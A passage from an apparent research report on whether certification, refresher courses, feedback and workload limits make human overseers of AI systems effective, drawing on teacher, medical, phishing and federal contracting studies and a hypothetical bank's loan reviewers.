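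The researchers predicted each pupil's score from the previous year's scores, family background, class and school, then checked whether pupils of certified teachers beat their predictions more often. Before these adjustments, pupils of uncertified teachers scored 0.13 standard deviations lower in maths than pupils of certified teachers, and pupils of Teaching Fellows scored 0.20 lower. Almost all of this gap came from differences between the pupils. After adjustment, neither group differed from certified teachers in maths, and Teaching Fellows were only 0.01 standard deviations behind in reading. The bank could similarly misjudge Jonas if it gave him the difficult files and then compared his error count with Marta's.

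Certification may have helped slightly at first. Uncertified teachers were 0.017 standard deviations behind certified ones in maths in their first year, but the gap had gone by their third. Kane and colleagues also note that earlier research had consistently failed to find that teachers with master's degrees were more effective, although most pay scales reward the degree.

Teachers with the same type of certification differed from each other far more than the types differed on average. Kane and colleagues estimated that the best quarter of elementary maths teachers raised scores by 0.33 standard deviations more than the worst quarter, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The gaps they found between types of certification were about 0.02 standard deviations, which would move the same pupil to the 51st.

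Kane and colleagues concluded that results from a teacher's first two years predict later effectiveness better than certification does. Pupils were not randomly assigned to teachers, and the study measured only test scores, not other aspects of teaching. Kane and colleagues also warn that attaching high stakes to such results could lead to narrower teaching or cheating. Loan review has no equivalent of pupils' yearly tests, so the bank would need something like seeded errors to judge a new reviewer during probation.

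### What a pass mark throws away

The exam scores in Gray's study predicted performance to some degree, whereas teacher certification, a simple yes or no, barely predicted it. The two occupations differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to the yes-or-no format. But reducing a score to a pass or fail does discard information, and the amount lost can be calculated.

Assume that scores follow a bell curve and that performance rises steadily with the score. The share of the score's predictive power that survives is then

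share kept = h² / (p × (1 − p))

where p is the proportion of people who pass and h is the height of the standard bell curve at the pass mark. (Predictive power here means the share of the variation in performance that the score explains.) If half the candidates pass, the certificate keeps 64% of it. If 90% pass, it keeps only 34%, because nearly everyone has the same result. Four tiers of equal size would keep about 86%, so a ladder can be more informative than a single certificate, provided that one exam places people on all its levels. A ladder whose levels depend on attending further courses gains nothing from this.

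A pass mark also exaggerates small differences. Intelego awards its certificate at 80%. If Marta scored 79% and Jonas 81% on a 100-question test, only Jonas would get a certificate, and it would look the same as one earned with 99%. But someone who can answer 80% of such questions will typically score about four points above or below that on a given test, so Marta might well beat Jonas if they both took the test again.

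According to Sensible Medicine, the 2025 study of the repeated test found that doctors in the second-lowest quarter of scores had 3.8 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays than those in the bottom quarter. The difference was 3.9 for the third quarter and 4.1 for the top one. These figures suggest that the main gap is between the bottom quarter and everyone else, but each has a margin of error of more than three deaths either way, so a steady improvement from quarter to quarter would fit the data as well. If only the bottom quarter stands out, a certificate that excluded it would keep most of the useful information, and higher tiers would add little.

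The repeated test ends in a pass or fail after five years of answers, although doctors receive progress reports before then. An employer who sees only the result can't tell a doctor who barely passed from one in the top quarter. The bank should therefore ask an AI certifier for Jonas's score and its margin of error as well as his level, though a certificate of attendance has no score.

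## Does compulsory continuing education change practice?

Knowledge goes out of date, so many professions make people renew their credentials, usually by attending courses. On average, these courses improve professionals' work slightly, with a smaller benefit to the people those professionals serve. The effect of making attendance compulsory is less clear. American doctors' exam scores rose a little after their states introduced or tightened course requirements. But at a Californian health system, staff who had just taken a mandatory yearly course fell for fake emails as often as staff who had taken it long before.

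### Hours, exams and reviews of work

The most common requirement for keeping a credential current is a set number of hours of training. Sixty-two American licensing boards require doctors to continue their education, according to the American College of Physicians' page *State Continuing Medical Education Requirements*. Vandergrift, Gray and Weng (2018) report in *Do State Continuing Medical Education Requirements for Physicians Improve Clinical Knowledge?* that the usual requirement is 15 to 50 hours a year and that doctors are mostly free to choose their topics. Pennsylvania required 100 hours every two years, including three on patient safety and risk management.

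Regulators check attendance more than learning. The Institute of Medicine's *Redesigning Continuing Education in the Health Professions* (2010) reported that many state medical boards audited 1% to 25% of doctors a year to check that they had completed their courses. Oregon's nursing board asked for copies of completion certificates. The rules for doctors also gave more credit for lectures than for self-assessment, although people often remember more from self-assessment.

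American accountants typically need 40 hours of continuing education a year. *An Examination Of The Support For Changes In CPE Regulations For Accountants* (Wessels, 2009) surveyed 1,957 accountants in North Carolina. Only 16% agreed that the courses benefited them personally, through knowledge, job prospects or earnings, though 46% thought the requirement protected the public. 10.5% wanted credit to depend on taking a test after each course.

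Re-examination checks what people still know. The American Board of Internal Medicine gave lifelong certificates until 1990. It had offered voluntary recertification since 1969, but fewer than 10% of eligible doctors took it up, according to *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA*. A certifier can also review a sample of someone's real cases, much as the ISO standard for Six Sigma provides for yearly reviews of Black Belts. Case review costs more than re-examination because someone qualified has to read the files.

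Researchers can judge these methods by what people know, how they behave at work, or the results for the people they serve. Suppose the bank's refresher teaches staff that the loan system sometimes misreads scanned payslips. Marta's knowledge has improved if she can answer a question about this a month later. Her behaviour has improved if she compares the income on the screen with the payslip more often. Applicants benefit only if those comparisons lead her to correct more wrong decisions. She could easily answer the question correctly and still skip the comparison when she is busy.

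### What courses achieve

*Continuing education meetings and workshops* (2021), a Cochrane review of 215 randomised trials involving more than 28,000 health professionals, found that attending courses, seminars and workshops increased how often they followed recommended practice by an average of 6.8 percentage points. The median gain was 4.0 points, and in a quarter of the comparisons the gain was 0.3 points or less. With the median gain, staff who made a recommended check on 60 of every 100 files would make it on 64.

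Patient outcomes improved less, by 3.3 points on average. The median improvement was 0.1, so the average depends on a minority of comparisons with larger gains. Cochrane rates the certainty of both findings as moderate. Its search for trials ended in 2016, but the reviewers think further trials comparing courses with no course are unlikely to change the result.

Courses seemed to produce larger gains when they were short and well attended, when staff took material home, and when staff had performed poorly beforehand. Setting goals, giving feedback and letting people compare themselves with colleagues also seemed to help. Courses changed simple behaviours more than complex ones, and were better at getting people to do more of something than less of it. That is discouraging for AI oversight, because finding a subtle error is complex, and a reviewer like Jonas, who overturns too many correct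 decisions, needs to object less.

These patterns come from comparing trials that differed in many other ways, so they are only hints. For example, lectures did better than interactive teaching in this analysis, but the few trials that compared the two directly were too weak to show which works better. Gains were also larger in trials with shorter follow-up, which suggests that they fade, and in trials with a high risk of bias.

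The trials test courses rather than the requirement to attend them. Researchers typically teach a particular practice and then measure whether people follow it, whereas a doctor who needs 50 hours by December can choose whichever courses are convenient. *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as a driver for learning* notes that people who study on their own tend to go over material in the order they first learned it, or stop too soon, instead of working on their weaknesses. The weakest doctors are especially poor at judging what they don't know. As Vandergrift and colleagues point out, conscientious doctors may claim credit for courses they would have attended anyway, in which case the rule adds paperwork without changing what they learn.

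### What the requirement adds

Vandergrift and colleagues tested whether doctors' exam scores improved more after new continuing education rules than the scores of doctors in states whose rules stayed the same. Between 2006 and 2013, Connecticut, Wyoming, Oregon and Washington, D.C. introduced requirements of 20 to 30 hours a year, and Alabama raised its own from 12 to 25. The study used scores for 19,563 general internists, who had all taken an ABIM exam when they first certified and a comparable one about ten years later.

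They did, by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a doctor from the 50th percentile to the 54th. California shortened the period doctors had to complete their hours but kept the yearly requirement the same, and this had no clear effect.

Only 1,043 of the doctors practised in the five places that increased their required hours, so the finding depends on a few policy changes. In an earlier version of the study, Vandergrift, Gray and Weng (2015) found that no single state was responsible for the finding. All three worked for ABIM, which also paid for the research.

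Every doctor in the study also chose to take an exam that put their certificate at risk. The exam may have led them to take their courses more seriously, or to choose ones relevant to it. Overseers who collect hours without facing an exam might learn less. But courses could also have a larger effect without an exam, because these doctors may already have learned much of the course material while revising.

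The study didn't follow patients, and any benefit to them would be hard to detect. In the exam-score study, hospital doctors in the top quarter of scores had about 2.8 fewer patient deaths per 1,000 stays than those in the bottom quarter. If scores follow a bell curve, the averages of these two groups are about 2.5 standard deviations apart. Even if knowledge caused the whole difference in deaths, a gain of 0.12 standard deviations would prevent only about one death in every 7,600 stays.

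Vandergrift's team summarise an older study by Patel and colleagues, which compared heart-attack care in the mid-1990s in states with and without a course requirement and found little difference. But care varies so much between states for other reasons that the study could have missed a modest benefit.

The Washington State Legislature has declared in statute that compulsory continuing education "has not been proven to be an effective method of guaranteeing or improving" licence holders' competence or the quality of care. Under the same statute, anyone proposing a new requirement should supply evidence that it works for the profession concerned. Supporters of a requirement for doctors could cite the rise in exam scores, but they would have much less evidence of better care. There appears to be no comparable study of AI overseers.

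### When doctors have to recertify

When ABIM ended lifelong certificates in 1990, it exempted doctors who already held one. Internists who certified in 1989 therefore never had to recertify, while those who certified in 1991 had to do so by 2001. *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014), another study that Gray led, compared how often Medicare patients of 974 internists from the 1989 group and 956 from the 1991 group were hospitalized for conditions that good outpatient care can often keep under control.

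The yearly rate of these hospital stays rose from 37.9 to 61.8 per 1,000 among patients of doctors who had to recertify, and from 37.0 to 61.4 among patients of exempt doctors. Both rates presumably rose because the patients were getting older. After adjustment, the two increases differed by 0.1 per 1,000, with a confidence interval from 1.7 fewer stays to 1.9 more for patients of doctors who had to recertify. The requirement therefore probably prevented no more than about 3% of these stays, if it prevented any.

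Costs grew by $167 less per patient per year (about 2.5% of the average cost) where doctors had to recertify. Perhaps these doctors ordered fewer needless tests. Preventable hospital stays rose by about the same amount in both groups, so this study shows no sign that the savings came from withholding needed care.

*Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification* (Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, 2014) compared 71 internists whose certificates expire with 34 whose certificates don't, at four medical centres for American veterans. It found no significant difference on any of ten measures, such as blood pressure control and screening for bowel cancer. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a large difference in either direction on some measures. The odds of beta-blocker use after a heart attack, for instance, could have been anywhere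 from 43% lower to 90% higher.

An exam can identify better doctors even if making everyone retake it does little to improve them. At the bank, yearly retesting might show that Marta's catch rate had fallen, but applicants would benefit only if someone acted on the result.

### A yearly course and ten fake emails

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into clicking a harmful link or revealing a password. Spotting one among ordinary emails is a little like spotting a wrong AI output among correct ones, and the simulated phishing emails that employers send their staff are a kind of seeded error.

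The largest recent test took place at UC San Diego Health, where 19,789 employees received one simulated phishing email in each of eight months in 2023 and researchers recorded who clicked (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025). All staff also had to complete a yearly online security course, whose videos and quizzes dealt heavily with this kind of deception. Due dates varied, so the researchers could compare staff who had just taken the course with those who had taken it many months earlier or were overdue.

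How recently people had taken the course made no significant difference to their odds of clicking. The odds were about 0.2% lower for each extra month since the course, which could be due to chance and is the opposite of what you would expect if the course worked.

Everyone had to take the course, so there was no untrained group. Recent and overdue staff would also have done equally well if the course had taught them something that lasted for years. Ho and colleagues think such a lasting effect is unlikely, because in earlier studies people lost their gains on security quizzes after four or five months, and in one case after one month.

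The health system also tested training for people who clicked, this time with a control group. It randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training page or to an error page that gave no advice. Those in the training groups clicked 17 fewer times per 1,000 emails than the control group.

The content of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake notice about a suspended Outlook account, but 30.8% clicked on a fake change to the vacation policy. If the bank tested Marta with different seeded errors before and after a refresher, it could easily mistake a simpler second set for progress. About 10% of the health system's staff clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth, so the bank would also need to test her with more than one error.

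The training couldn't teach much to staff who ignored it. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. People who had completed an interactive exercise were later about 19% less likely to click than those who had received one without finishing it. They may already have been more careful, but completing a page of plain advice had no such benefit, which suggests the exercise itself taught them something.

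This doesn't mean employers should force everyone to finish training. Lain, Jost and Matetic (2024) concluded in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* that even the most susceptible employees fall for phishing because of inattention rather than lack of knowledge, and that enforcing training doesn't help. Ho's team reports that, in that study, staff who were only warned about the consequences of failing again did as well as those who were trained.

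Results in other trials range from harm to clear benefit. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that training people after they clicked could make them more susceptible to phishing. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an experiment by Jensen and colleagues with 355 university students and staff, in which mindfulness training left people less susceptible than either more training in rules or no further training. This fits the idea that inattention is the problem, but the test came only ten days after the training.

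Ho and colleagues counted only clicks on fake emails. They don't report how often staff ignored genuine ones, so some of the small improvement could come from general wariness, which would also lead staff to treat more genuine emails as fake. Marta may pay more attention than most hospital staff, because reviewing is her main task and they deal with email on the side. But she may also be the only person at the bank who sees a wrong decision before the letter goes out, whereas a company can detect a phishing campaign quickly if a few of its thousands of employees report it, as Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun found.

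### Feedback on a person's own work

If people already know what to do, showing them how often they fail to do it may help more than another lesson. Audit and feedback does this by measuring a professional's work against a standard and telling them the result. The latest edition of Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2026) covers 292 randomised trials, mostly with doctors.

| Gain in recommended practice | Courses | Audit and feedback |
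|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.8 points | 6.2 points |
| Median | 4.0 points | 2.7 points |
| Middle half of results | 0.3 to 13.0 points | 0.0 to 8.6 points |
| Certainty of the evidence | Moderate | Moderate |

So feedback doesn't have a larger average effect than courses. The figures aren't directly comparable, though, because they come from different trials, and 56% of the groups in the feedback trials also received some education. In six trials that compared courses with other ways of changing behaviour, courses did better by about 10 points, but Cochrane rates this evidence as low certainty.

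Feedback seemed to work best when it was about an individual rather than a team, compared that person with top performers, came from a respected colleague, and included advice on how to improve. Combining written feedback with a conversation also seemed to help. Repeated feedback had smaller effects, which surprised the reviewers. As with the courses, these are comparisons between trials, so the differences may have other causes. Researchers may, for example, have repeated feedback where habits were hardest to change.

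The bank's strongest reason to prefer feedback is that Marta and Jonas make different mistakes. In the earlier example, Marta missed 30 of 50 wrong decisions, while Jonas overturned 95 correct ones. A general course on being more critical might help Marta and make Jonas worse. Individual results, unlike a team average, would show Marta what she had missed and Jonas which decisions he should have left alone.

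Feedback is harder to give in loan review than in much of medicine, where an auditor can often compare a prescription with a guideline. The bank would have to plant errors or ask an experienced loan officer to review a sample again. If that officer also trusts the system too much, Marta will learn the same mistakes from the feedback.

### Refreshers for a system that keeps changing

Suppose the bank holds its AI refresher every January and updates its loan system in January, April, July and October. The course covers the January version, which staff use for three months. For the other nine months, Marta works with versions released after she took the course, though her certificate is still valid. Most of what a doctor learns on a course stays true for longer than three months, so yearly training hours suit medicine better than they suit AI oversight.

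How much this matters depends on what each update changes. Marta should compare incomes with payslips whichever version she is using. But if the April version reads payslips correctly but misjudges self-employed people, she will look for errors in the wrong place because she learned the old fault. She may also need new practice, since people in the spacecraft experiment who had practised with missed alarms were hardly any better at rejecting wrong diagnoses.

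The bank could therefore train staff after each significant update. Reviewers could get a short briefing on what had changed, then check a batch of the new version's decisions, including some planted errors, and see their own results. Four half-hour sessions would take no more time than one two-hour course. The bank would first have to find out what mistakes the new version makes, which would be difficult if the supplier changed its model without notice.

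No trial seems to have compared such a scheme with a yearly course for AI overseers. The Cochrane reviews offer some indirect support, since short courses and courses with feedback did better, but repeated feedback had weaker results, which suggests that staff could tire of it. The bank might start with updates that change which errors the system makes, and skip those that only change the screen layout. It could keep the January course for matters that change slowly, such as lending law and whom to call when the system has to stop.

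## When does certification change how people oversee, and when does it only document compliance?

Even when Marta's certificate is out of date, the bank can show it to an inspector. Certification is most likely to change how she works if the bank also gives her the time, information and authority to act on what she knows. It is most likely to document compliance without changing her work when outsiders can see certificates but not the quality of the checking, and when careful checking is expensive. American auditors have found such gaps between certification and practice among the certified officials who monitor government contractors. A certificate might also help an overseer stand up to a manager, but there is little direct evidence that it does.

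### Why an employer might buy certificates and change nothing else

The idea of decoupling comes from the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977). In *Institutionalized Organizations*, they asked why organisations have so many official procedures when research kept finding that people often ignore them. They argued that having the departments, programmes and qualified staff that society considers proper brings an organisation trust and resources and protects it against claims of negligence, whether or not it makes the organisation more efficient.

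But official procedures often fit daily work badly because they are general and cases differ, and following them costs money. If managers checked closely whether the procedures worked, they would create a public record of the mismatch. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations therefore keep the procedures, let staff work out informally how to do the job, and avoid collecting data on results. One of their examples was hospitals that count the patients they treat and try to ignore how many they cure.

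This can happen without deceit. Managers and staff assume that everyone is doing their job properly, and many work hard to make that true. The bank's directors could sincerely believe that certified reviewers have made lending safer, while the letters go out as fast as before and with the same mistakes.

Meyer and Rowan illustrated their theory with examples but didn't test it, so their paper can't show that any particular certification scheme is decoupled. It does suggest that decoupling is more likely where results are hard to inspect. Customers and governments can inspect a car, so a carmaker can't survive for long on good procedures alone, but it is much harder to inspect what a school has taught someone. Loan review is more like schooling, because a rejected applicant sees the decision but not whether Marta opened the file.

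Cost is the other condition. The bank pays for a course once, while careful checking adds to salaries or slows decisions every day. If a regulator gives equal credit for both, the course is the cheaper way to comply.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) applies a similar argument to the AI Act. The Act requires people who are able to override a system, but regulators can observe only that the employer assigned and trained someone, which Bauer calls "a poor proxy". Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, also thinks a regulator can't verify the ability to override any better than a client can. That seems too pessimistic, since a regulator could ask the bank for its reviewers' results on seeded errors.

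A course can fail to change behaviour without being a case of decoupling. UC San Diego Health's yearly security course apparently didn't stop staff clicking on fake emails, but the health system let researchers count the clicks and publish the results. An organisation that wanted only the appearance of training would have had good reason not to measure the clicks.

### Certified people who watch contractors

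The American government has tiered certification for people whose job resembles AI oversight. When an agency hires a company to guard a building or provide emergency housing, a contracting officer signs the contract and often appoints a contracting officer's representative to monitor the work. Representatives inspect sites and review the contractor's reports and invoices. They can't change the price, quality or delivery terms, so they must take serious problems to the contracting officer.

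The certificate for civilian agencies has had three levels since 2011, when they replaced a single level. The Federal Acquisition Institute's *FAC-COR Certification Requirements* sets them out as follows.

| Level | Training | Previous experience as a representative | Suitable contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 8 hours | None | Low risk, such as buying supplies |
| II | 40 hours | 1 year | Moderate to high complexity |
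| III | 60 hours | 2 years | The most complex and important |

In January 2026 the government reduced the continuing education it requires of contracting officers but did not change the requirement for their representatives, according to the *Continuous Learning Requirement Update from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy* (2026).

This tiered scheme suits oversight better than the British register of AI practitioners does. Representatives at higher levels still monitor contractors, but on riskier contracts, although those at Level III often manage programmes as well. Certification also depends on experience of the job itself. If tiers alone could produce good oversight, this scheme would be a promising place to look for it.

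### What auditors found

For *Homeland Security* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed 55 programme managers, contracting officers and representatives at the Department of Homeland Security. Of these, 41 described their workload as at least a moderate problem. Some were working as both representative and programme manager. Most said that certification and training caused them no more than some difficulty.

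The department nevertheless responded mainly with professional development, including mentoring and temporary postings to other offices. Some staff pointed out that the postings increased the workload of colleagues who stayed. Officials tracked attendance, course feedback and the percentage of staff with certificates, but not whether the programmes had prepared people better for their work. This is the pattern Meyer and Rowan described, though officials may also have chosen these figures because they were easy to collect.

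The interviews are limited evidence because GAO did not choose a representative sample, and people notice overwork more easily than gaps in their own knowledge. The department rejected three of GAO's four recommendations. GAO found a similar lack of workload information at the Social Security Administration, which had made only limited workload assessments for representatives on its computer hardware and service contracts.

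GAO's *Disaster Contracting* (2025) examined 15 contracts at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). On one, the representative was supposed to record complaints and discrepancies as the work went on, but filled in the forms after GAO's site visit, 14 months into the contract. Forms completed for the auditor can't have helped anyone monitor the contractor during those months.

Another representative oversaw a contract worth nearly $51 million to house FEMA staff after floods in Kentucky. FEMA had set measurable targets, such as finishing construction of a site within 36 hours, but the representative generally didn't use them. The representative inspected the sites by eye with an informal checklist, kept no copies of it, and otherwise relied mainly on the contractor's own daily reports. The monitoring may have been better than the records show. But Marta would be relying on an AI system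 in much the same way as the representative relied on the contractor's reports if she judged a loan decision by the system's explanation without looking at the payslip.

On eight of the 15 contracts, GAO found people doing oversight work without the required certificate or authorisation. On one housing contract, only 25 of the 35 specialists who inspected sites had the certificate. Across FEMA, 378 of 2,477 representatives had expired certificates, although officials said they kept those people off active contracts.

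GAO recommended that FEMA make sure its overseers were certified and authorised, which was reasonable because FEMA was breaking its own rules. But GAO didn't compare inspections by certified and uncertified staff, so its audit doesn't show that the missing certificates led to worse oversight. Some security managers without the paperwork may have done useful work. FEMA told GAO that its security managers had made guards wear the correct uniform and use the required holster. An outside auditor can count certificates much more easily than it can judge a year-old inspection, which gives agencies a reason to put certificates first.

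The staff seemed to value practice more. Staff on nine of the 15 contracts said the required training gave a high-level overview of their duties. Officials on ten contracts said people needed on-the-job training to become effective.

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2016), the Defense Department's internal auditor, reviewed 16 contracts in Afghanistan and found that representatives had generally met the training requirements. They and their colleagues in the country could oversee 12 of the contracts effectively, but for the other four, the organisations in charge had not set up a proper oversight framework. The inspector general also told one army command to make sure that future representatives had enough time for the job.

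Lack of expertise was another problem. In 2011 GAO had told Congress that the military did not always consider technical knowledge before choosing a representative. HuffPost reports that the guard tower staircases at one base were unsafe to climb, and that nobody found the defective welding early because the representative didn't know enough about construction. More training on contract rules would probably not have helped. This fits the evidence from nurses and radiologists, in which people who knew the subject were better at resisting wrong advice from AI.

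But these audits don't show that training is useless. GAO's *Operational Contract Support*, published in 2012, concluded that there were too few representatives and that the existing training did not fully prepare them for Afghanistan. MeriTalk reports that an audit of a $17.5 billion contract for computer services found that representatives had not received proper training and often lacked experience. They also failed to document inspections consistently, sent in reports late and did not review some payment claims. Better training might have prevented some of these failures. Auditors also tend to look where they expect trouble, so we can't judge from their findings how common these problems are.

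### From three levels to one

Representatives still have three levels of certification, but the officials who award and sign contracts no longer do. GAO reports that in February 2023 civilian agencies replaced the three levels of their contracting certificate with a single one, based on the skills in the Defense Department's model. The Defense Department had already dropped the three levels for its own contracting staff in a reform called Back-to-Basics. It said it wanted fewer required courses early in a career and more training that suited a person's job and came when they needed it.

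The department's reasons for the change concern the use of training time, and they would make sense even if staff at the top level had performed best. The change therefore doesn't show that the old levels had failed to improve performance. But the same reasons are grounds for not requiring everyone to take a long series of general courses. At the bank, they would be grounds for using one common certificate for all reviewers.

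Agencies also accept one certificate in place of another. According to FAI's *Reciprocity with Other Certifications*, anyone with the new contracting certificate automatically meets the requirements for every level of the representatives' certificate. A contracting specialist can therefore qualify for Level III without the two years of monitoring contractors that other candidates need. This saves experienced staff from repeating courses, but it makes Level III a less reliable sign that someone has monitored contractors.

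### Seventy-two seconds for each decision

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) summarises four conditions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. The table applies them to the bank to show how much a certificate could do for Marta.

| Condition | What it means for Marta | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can reverse a decision or stop the system | The bank and the system's supplier |
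| Epistemic access | She has enough knowledge and information to recognise a mistake | Marta, her trainers, the bank and the supplier |
| Self-control | She is alert and in charge of her own actions | Marta, and whoever sets her hours |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to do the job properly | Marta, and whoever sets her targets |

A course mainly improves the knowledge part of the second condition, though it may also affect her motivation.

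Time matters for several of these conditions. If the bank expects Marta to review 300 decisions in a six-hour shift, she has 72 seconds for each one, without breaks, and Jonas has the same amount of time even though he holds an advanced certificate.

Suppose that a proper check takes four minutes, because she has to open the file, compare the income with the payslip and look for anything unusual. She can check 90 of the 300 decisions this way if she approves the rest unread. If the errors are spread evenly,

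overall catch rate = share of decisions checked × catch rate when checking

If she finds 80% of the errors in the files she checks, her overall catch rate is 0.30 × 0.80, or 24%. If an advanced course raises the 80% to 90%, her overall catch rate rises to 27%. If the bank instead halves her workload to 150 decisions, she can properly check 60% of them, and her catch rate doubles to 48% without any course.

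Training could do better than this if it taught her which files to check. If Jonas has learned to pick out 90 files that contain 60% of the errors, he also reaches 48%, even with 300 decisions to review. Skill still matters under the time limit, which makes it especially valuable to know where this particular system goes wrong.

Faas and colleagues gave people a similar problem in four workshops, where groups of three experts in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops were about designing better screens, so they are evidence of how people experience such work, not of how many errors each approach catches.

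The time limit can also discourage people from objecting. If reversing a decision requires a ten-minute written explanation, each reversal takes as long as about eight other decisions. A reviewer who is behind schedule then has a strong reason to decide that the system was probably right. *Empower your people*, from New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, warns that people tend to defer to outputs that look authoritative, particularly under time pressure. It advises organisations testing AI to examine how human reviewers engage with it as well as what it produces.

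Responsibilities can be unclear even when there is enough time. Gaube and colleagues applied a template for documenting oversight to a hiring example with two official overseers. Writing down their roles revealed a risk that each would leave the job to the other. Certifying both overseers at the highest level might not have revealed it.

Once Article 26 applies, the bank will be able to prove with a letter and a course record that it assigned and trained Marta. It may be less eager to produce evidence of her authority and support, but its computers probably record the number of decisions per shift, the time she spends on each file and who can reverse a decision. An inspector who asked for these records as well as the certificates would make decoupling harder.

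### What a certificate could give an overseer besides knowledge

Supporters of certification can reply that this account treats a certificate as only a record of training. Even if Marta learned nothing new on the course, the certificate might change what she feels obliged to do and what she can refuse.

Suppose the certifier's code of conduct forbids certificate holders to approve a file they haven't read. Marta now has a duty to somebody outside the bank. She may also start to see herself less as a clerk who has to clear a queue and more as a member of a profession whose job is to find mistakes. If her manager tells her to get through 400 decisions a shift, she can answer that she would lose her certificate, which is harder to dismiss than a personal objection. If wrong decisions get through, the bank and the certifier know who approved them and can ask why.

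Meyer and Rowan themselves offer some support for this. They wrote that professional status is more than a way to avoid inspection, because it "binds both supervisors and subordinates to act in good faith". That commitment may be the best protection available where nobody can inspect the work closely. But this too is theory, and they didn't measure whether professionals behaved better.

In early 2023, the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) spoke to experts in areas such as aerospace, nuclear safety, cybersecurity and medical devices. Its *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) observes that accidents are extremely rare in aerospace and nuclear power, where the law imposes strict safety requirements and certification is a way to show compliance. That is encouraging, but these industries also have backup systems, accident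 investigations and powerful inspectors, so certification can't be the only reason accidents are rare. CDEI was also writing about people and companies that assess AI systems for others, whose work is more like an auditor's than Marta's.

The experts' views offer some support for the idea of a professional identity. CDEI reports that the loss of engineering knowledge, for example in aerospace, may contribute to serious accidents, and that a strong professional community can reduce this risk by sharing what its members know. Certified reviewers at different banks could warn each other about faults in the same loan system. They could do this without certificates, but a certifier that already has their contact details would make it easier.

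CDEI also found that certification can fail when certifiers compete by making their requirements easier, until people can get a certificate without meeting the standard. This damages honest schemes too, because employers can't tell them from the lax ones. CDEI's remedies include ways to complain about a certifier and the power to remove one that performs badly. CDEI adds that credible schemes are open about how they assess people and what the results mean. An AI certificate that people earn by attending and never lose would give Marta very little support in challenging her manager.

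Certification may also be coming too early. In the fields CDEI looked at, it was consistently one of the last parts of the system to mature, after principles, standards and assessment methods. CDEI suggested in 2023 that voluntary AI schemes might not yet be developed enough to establish trust. According to BCS, the British professional body for computing, the government has since published a roadmap for making AI assurance more of a profession. For overseers like Marta, there is still no agreed test of the skill a certificate would confirm.

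The argument about refusing orders is also weak if Marta needs no licence, because her manager can then give the 400 decisions to someone without a certificate. Her refusal matters only if the bank, an insurer or the law reserves the job for certified staff and someone enforces that rule. FEMA had reserved oversight for certified and authorised people, but GAO found others doing it on more than half of the contracts it examined.

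Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers may become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused. After a scandal, the bank could present Marta's certificate as proof that she knew what to do and leave out the 72 seconds, which would protect the people who set her workload.

In the American scheme, a representative's authority comes from a separate document, a designation letter in which the contracting officer specifies how far the representative may act on the officer's behalf. Agencies can neglect this document too. The Defense Department's inspector general checked 24 letters from Afghanistan, all written after new rules took effect in 2015, and found that none complied. For example, the representatives' own managers had not signed them. The inspector general warned that representatives might not know which responsibilities they were accepting.

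The bank could write a similar letter for Marta, stating which decisions she may reverse, when she may stop the system, how many files she has to review in a shift, and whom to tell if her manager overrules her. If her manager had signed the letter, she could point to it when asked to review 400 files. The bank might reasonably require a certificate before issuing the letter, but the letter would protect her even if she had learned nothing from getting the certificate.

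## What happens to a credential as more people hold it?

The bank might reasonably want Marta to hold a certificate before it gives her a letter of authority. Once nearly every applicant has the same certificate, the bank can't use it to choose between them and may start asking for a higher one. The certifier may also make its exam easier, or the knowledge it tests may go out of date. AI credentials are spreading fast enough for all of this to happen, but there is little direct evidence yet of how much it has happened.

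### A credential that teaches nothing

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how a credential can help employers identify able workers even if earning it teaches workers nothing. Suppose able workers are worth 2 to an employer and other workers 1, but the employer can't tell them apart when hiring. Anyone can obtain a credential of length y. Earning it requires money, time and effort worth y for other workers, but only y/2 for able workers, perhaps because they find the exam easier. The employer pays 2 to people with the credential and 1 to those without it.

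Other workers will do without the credential if the higher wage, minus the cost, would leave them with less than 1:

2 − y < 1, so y > 1

Able workers will obtain it if they would end up with more than 1:

2 − y/2 > 1, so y < 2

Only able workers therefore obtain a credential whose length is between 1 and 2.

| Length of credential | What other workers would keep | What able workers would keep | Who obtains it |
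|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | Everyone |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Able workers only |
| 2.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | Nobody |

With a length of 1.5, the employer finds that everyone with the credential is worth 2 and keeps paying them 2. With a length of 0.8, it would find that many holders are worth only 1 and would cut their pay.

This sorting can leave both groups worse off. If half the workers are able and no credential exists, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. Once a credential of length 1.5 exists, other workers get 1 and able workers keep 1.25 after the cost of earning it. Able workers gain only if they are scarce. If one worker in five is able, for example, everyone gets 1.2 without a credential, slightly less than the 1.25 able workers keep with one. Spence accepts that society may still benefit if employers use the information to match people to jobs, as the bank would if it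 gave its hardest files to its ablest reviewers.

A longer credential doesn't sort people any better, though. Lengthening it from 1.2 to 1.8 raises the cost to able workers from 0.6 to 0.9, but the employer learns nothing more. The 150-hour rule for American accountants may be a real example, since it added a year of college without clearly producing better accountants.

### When the cost has nothing to do with the skill

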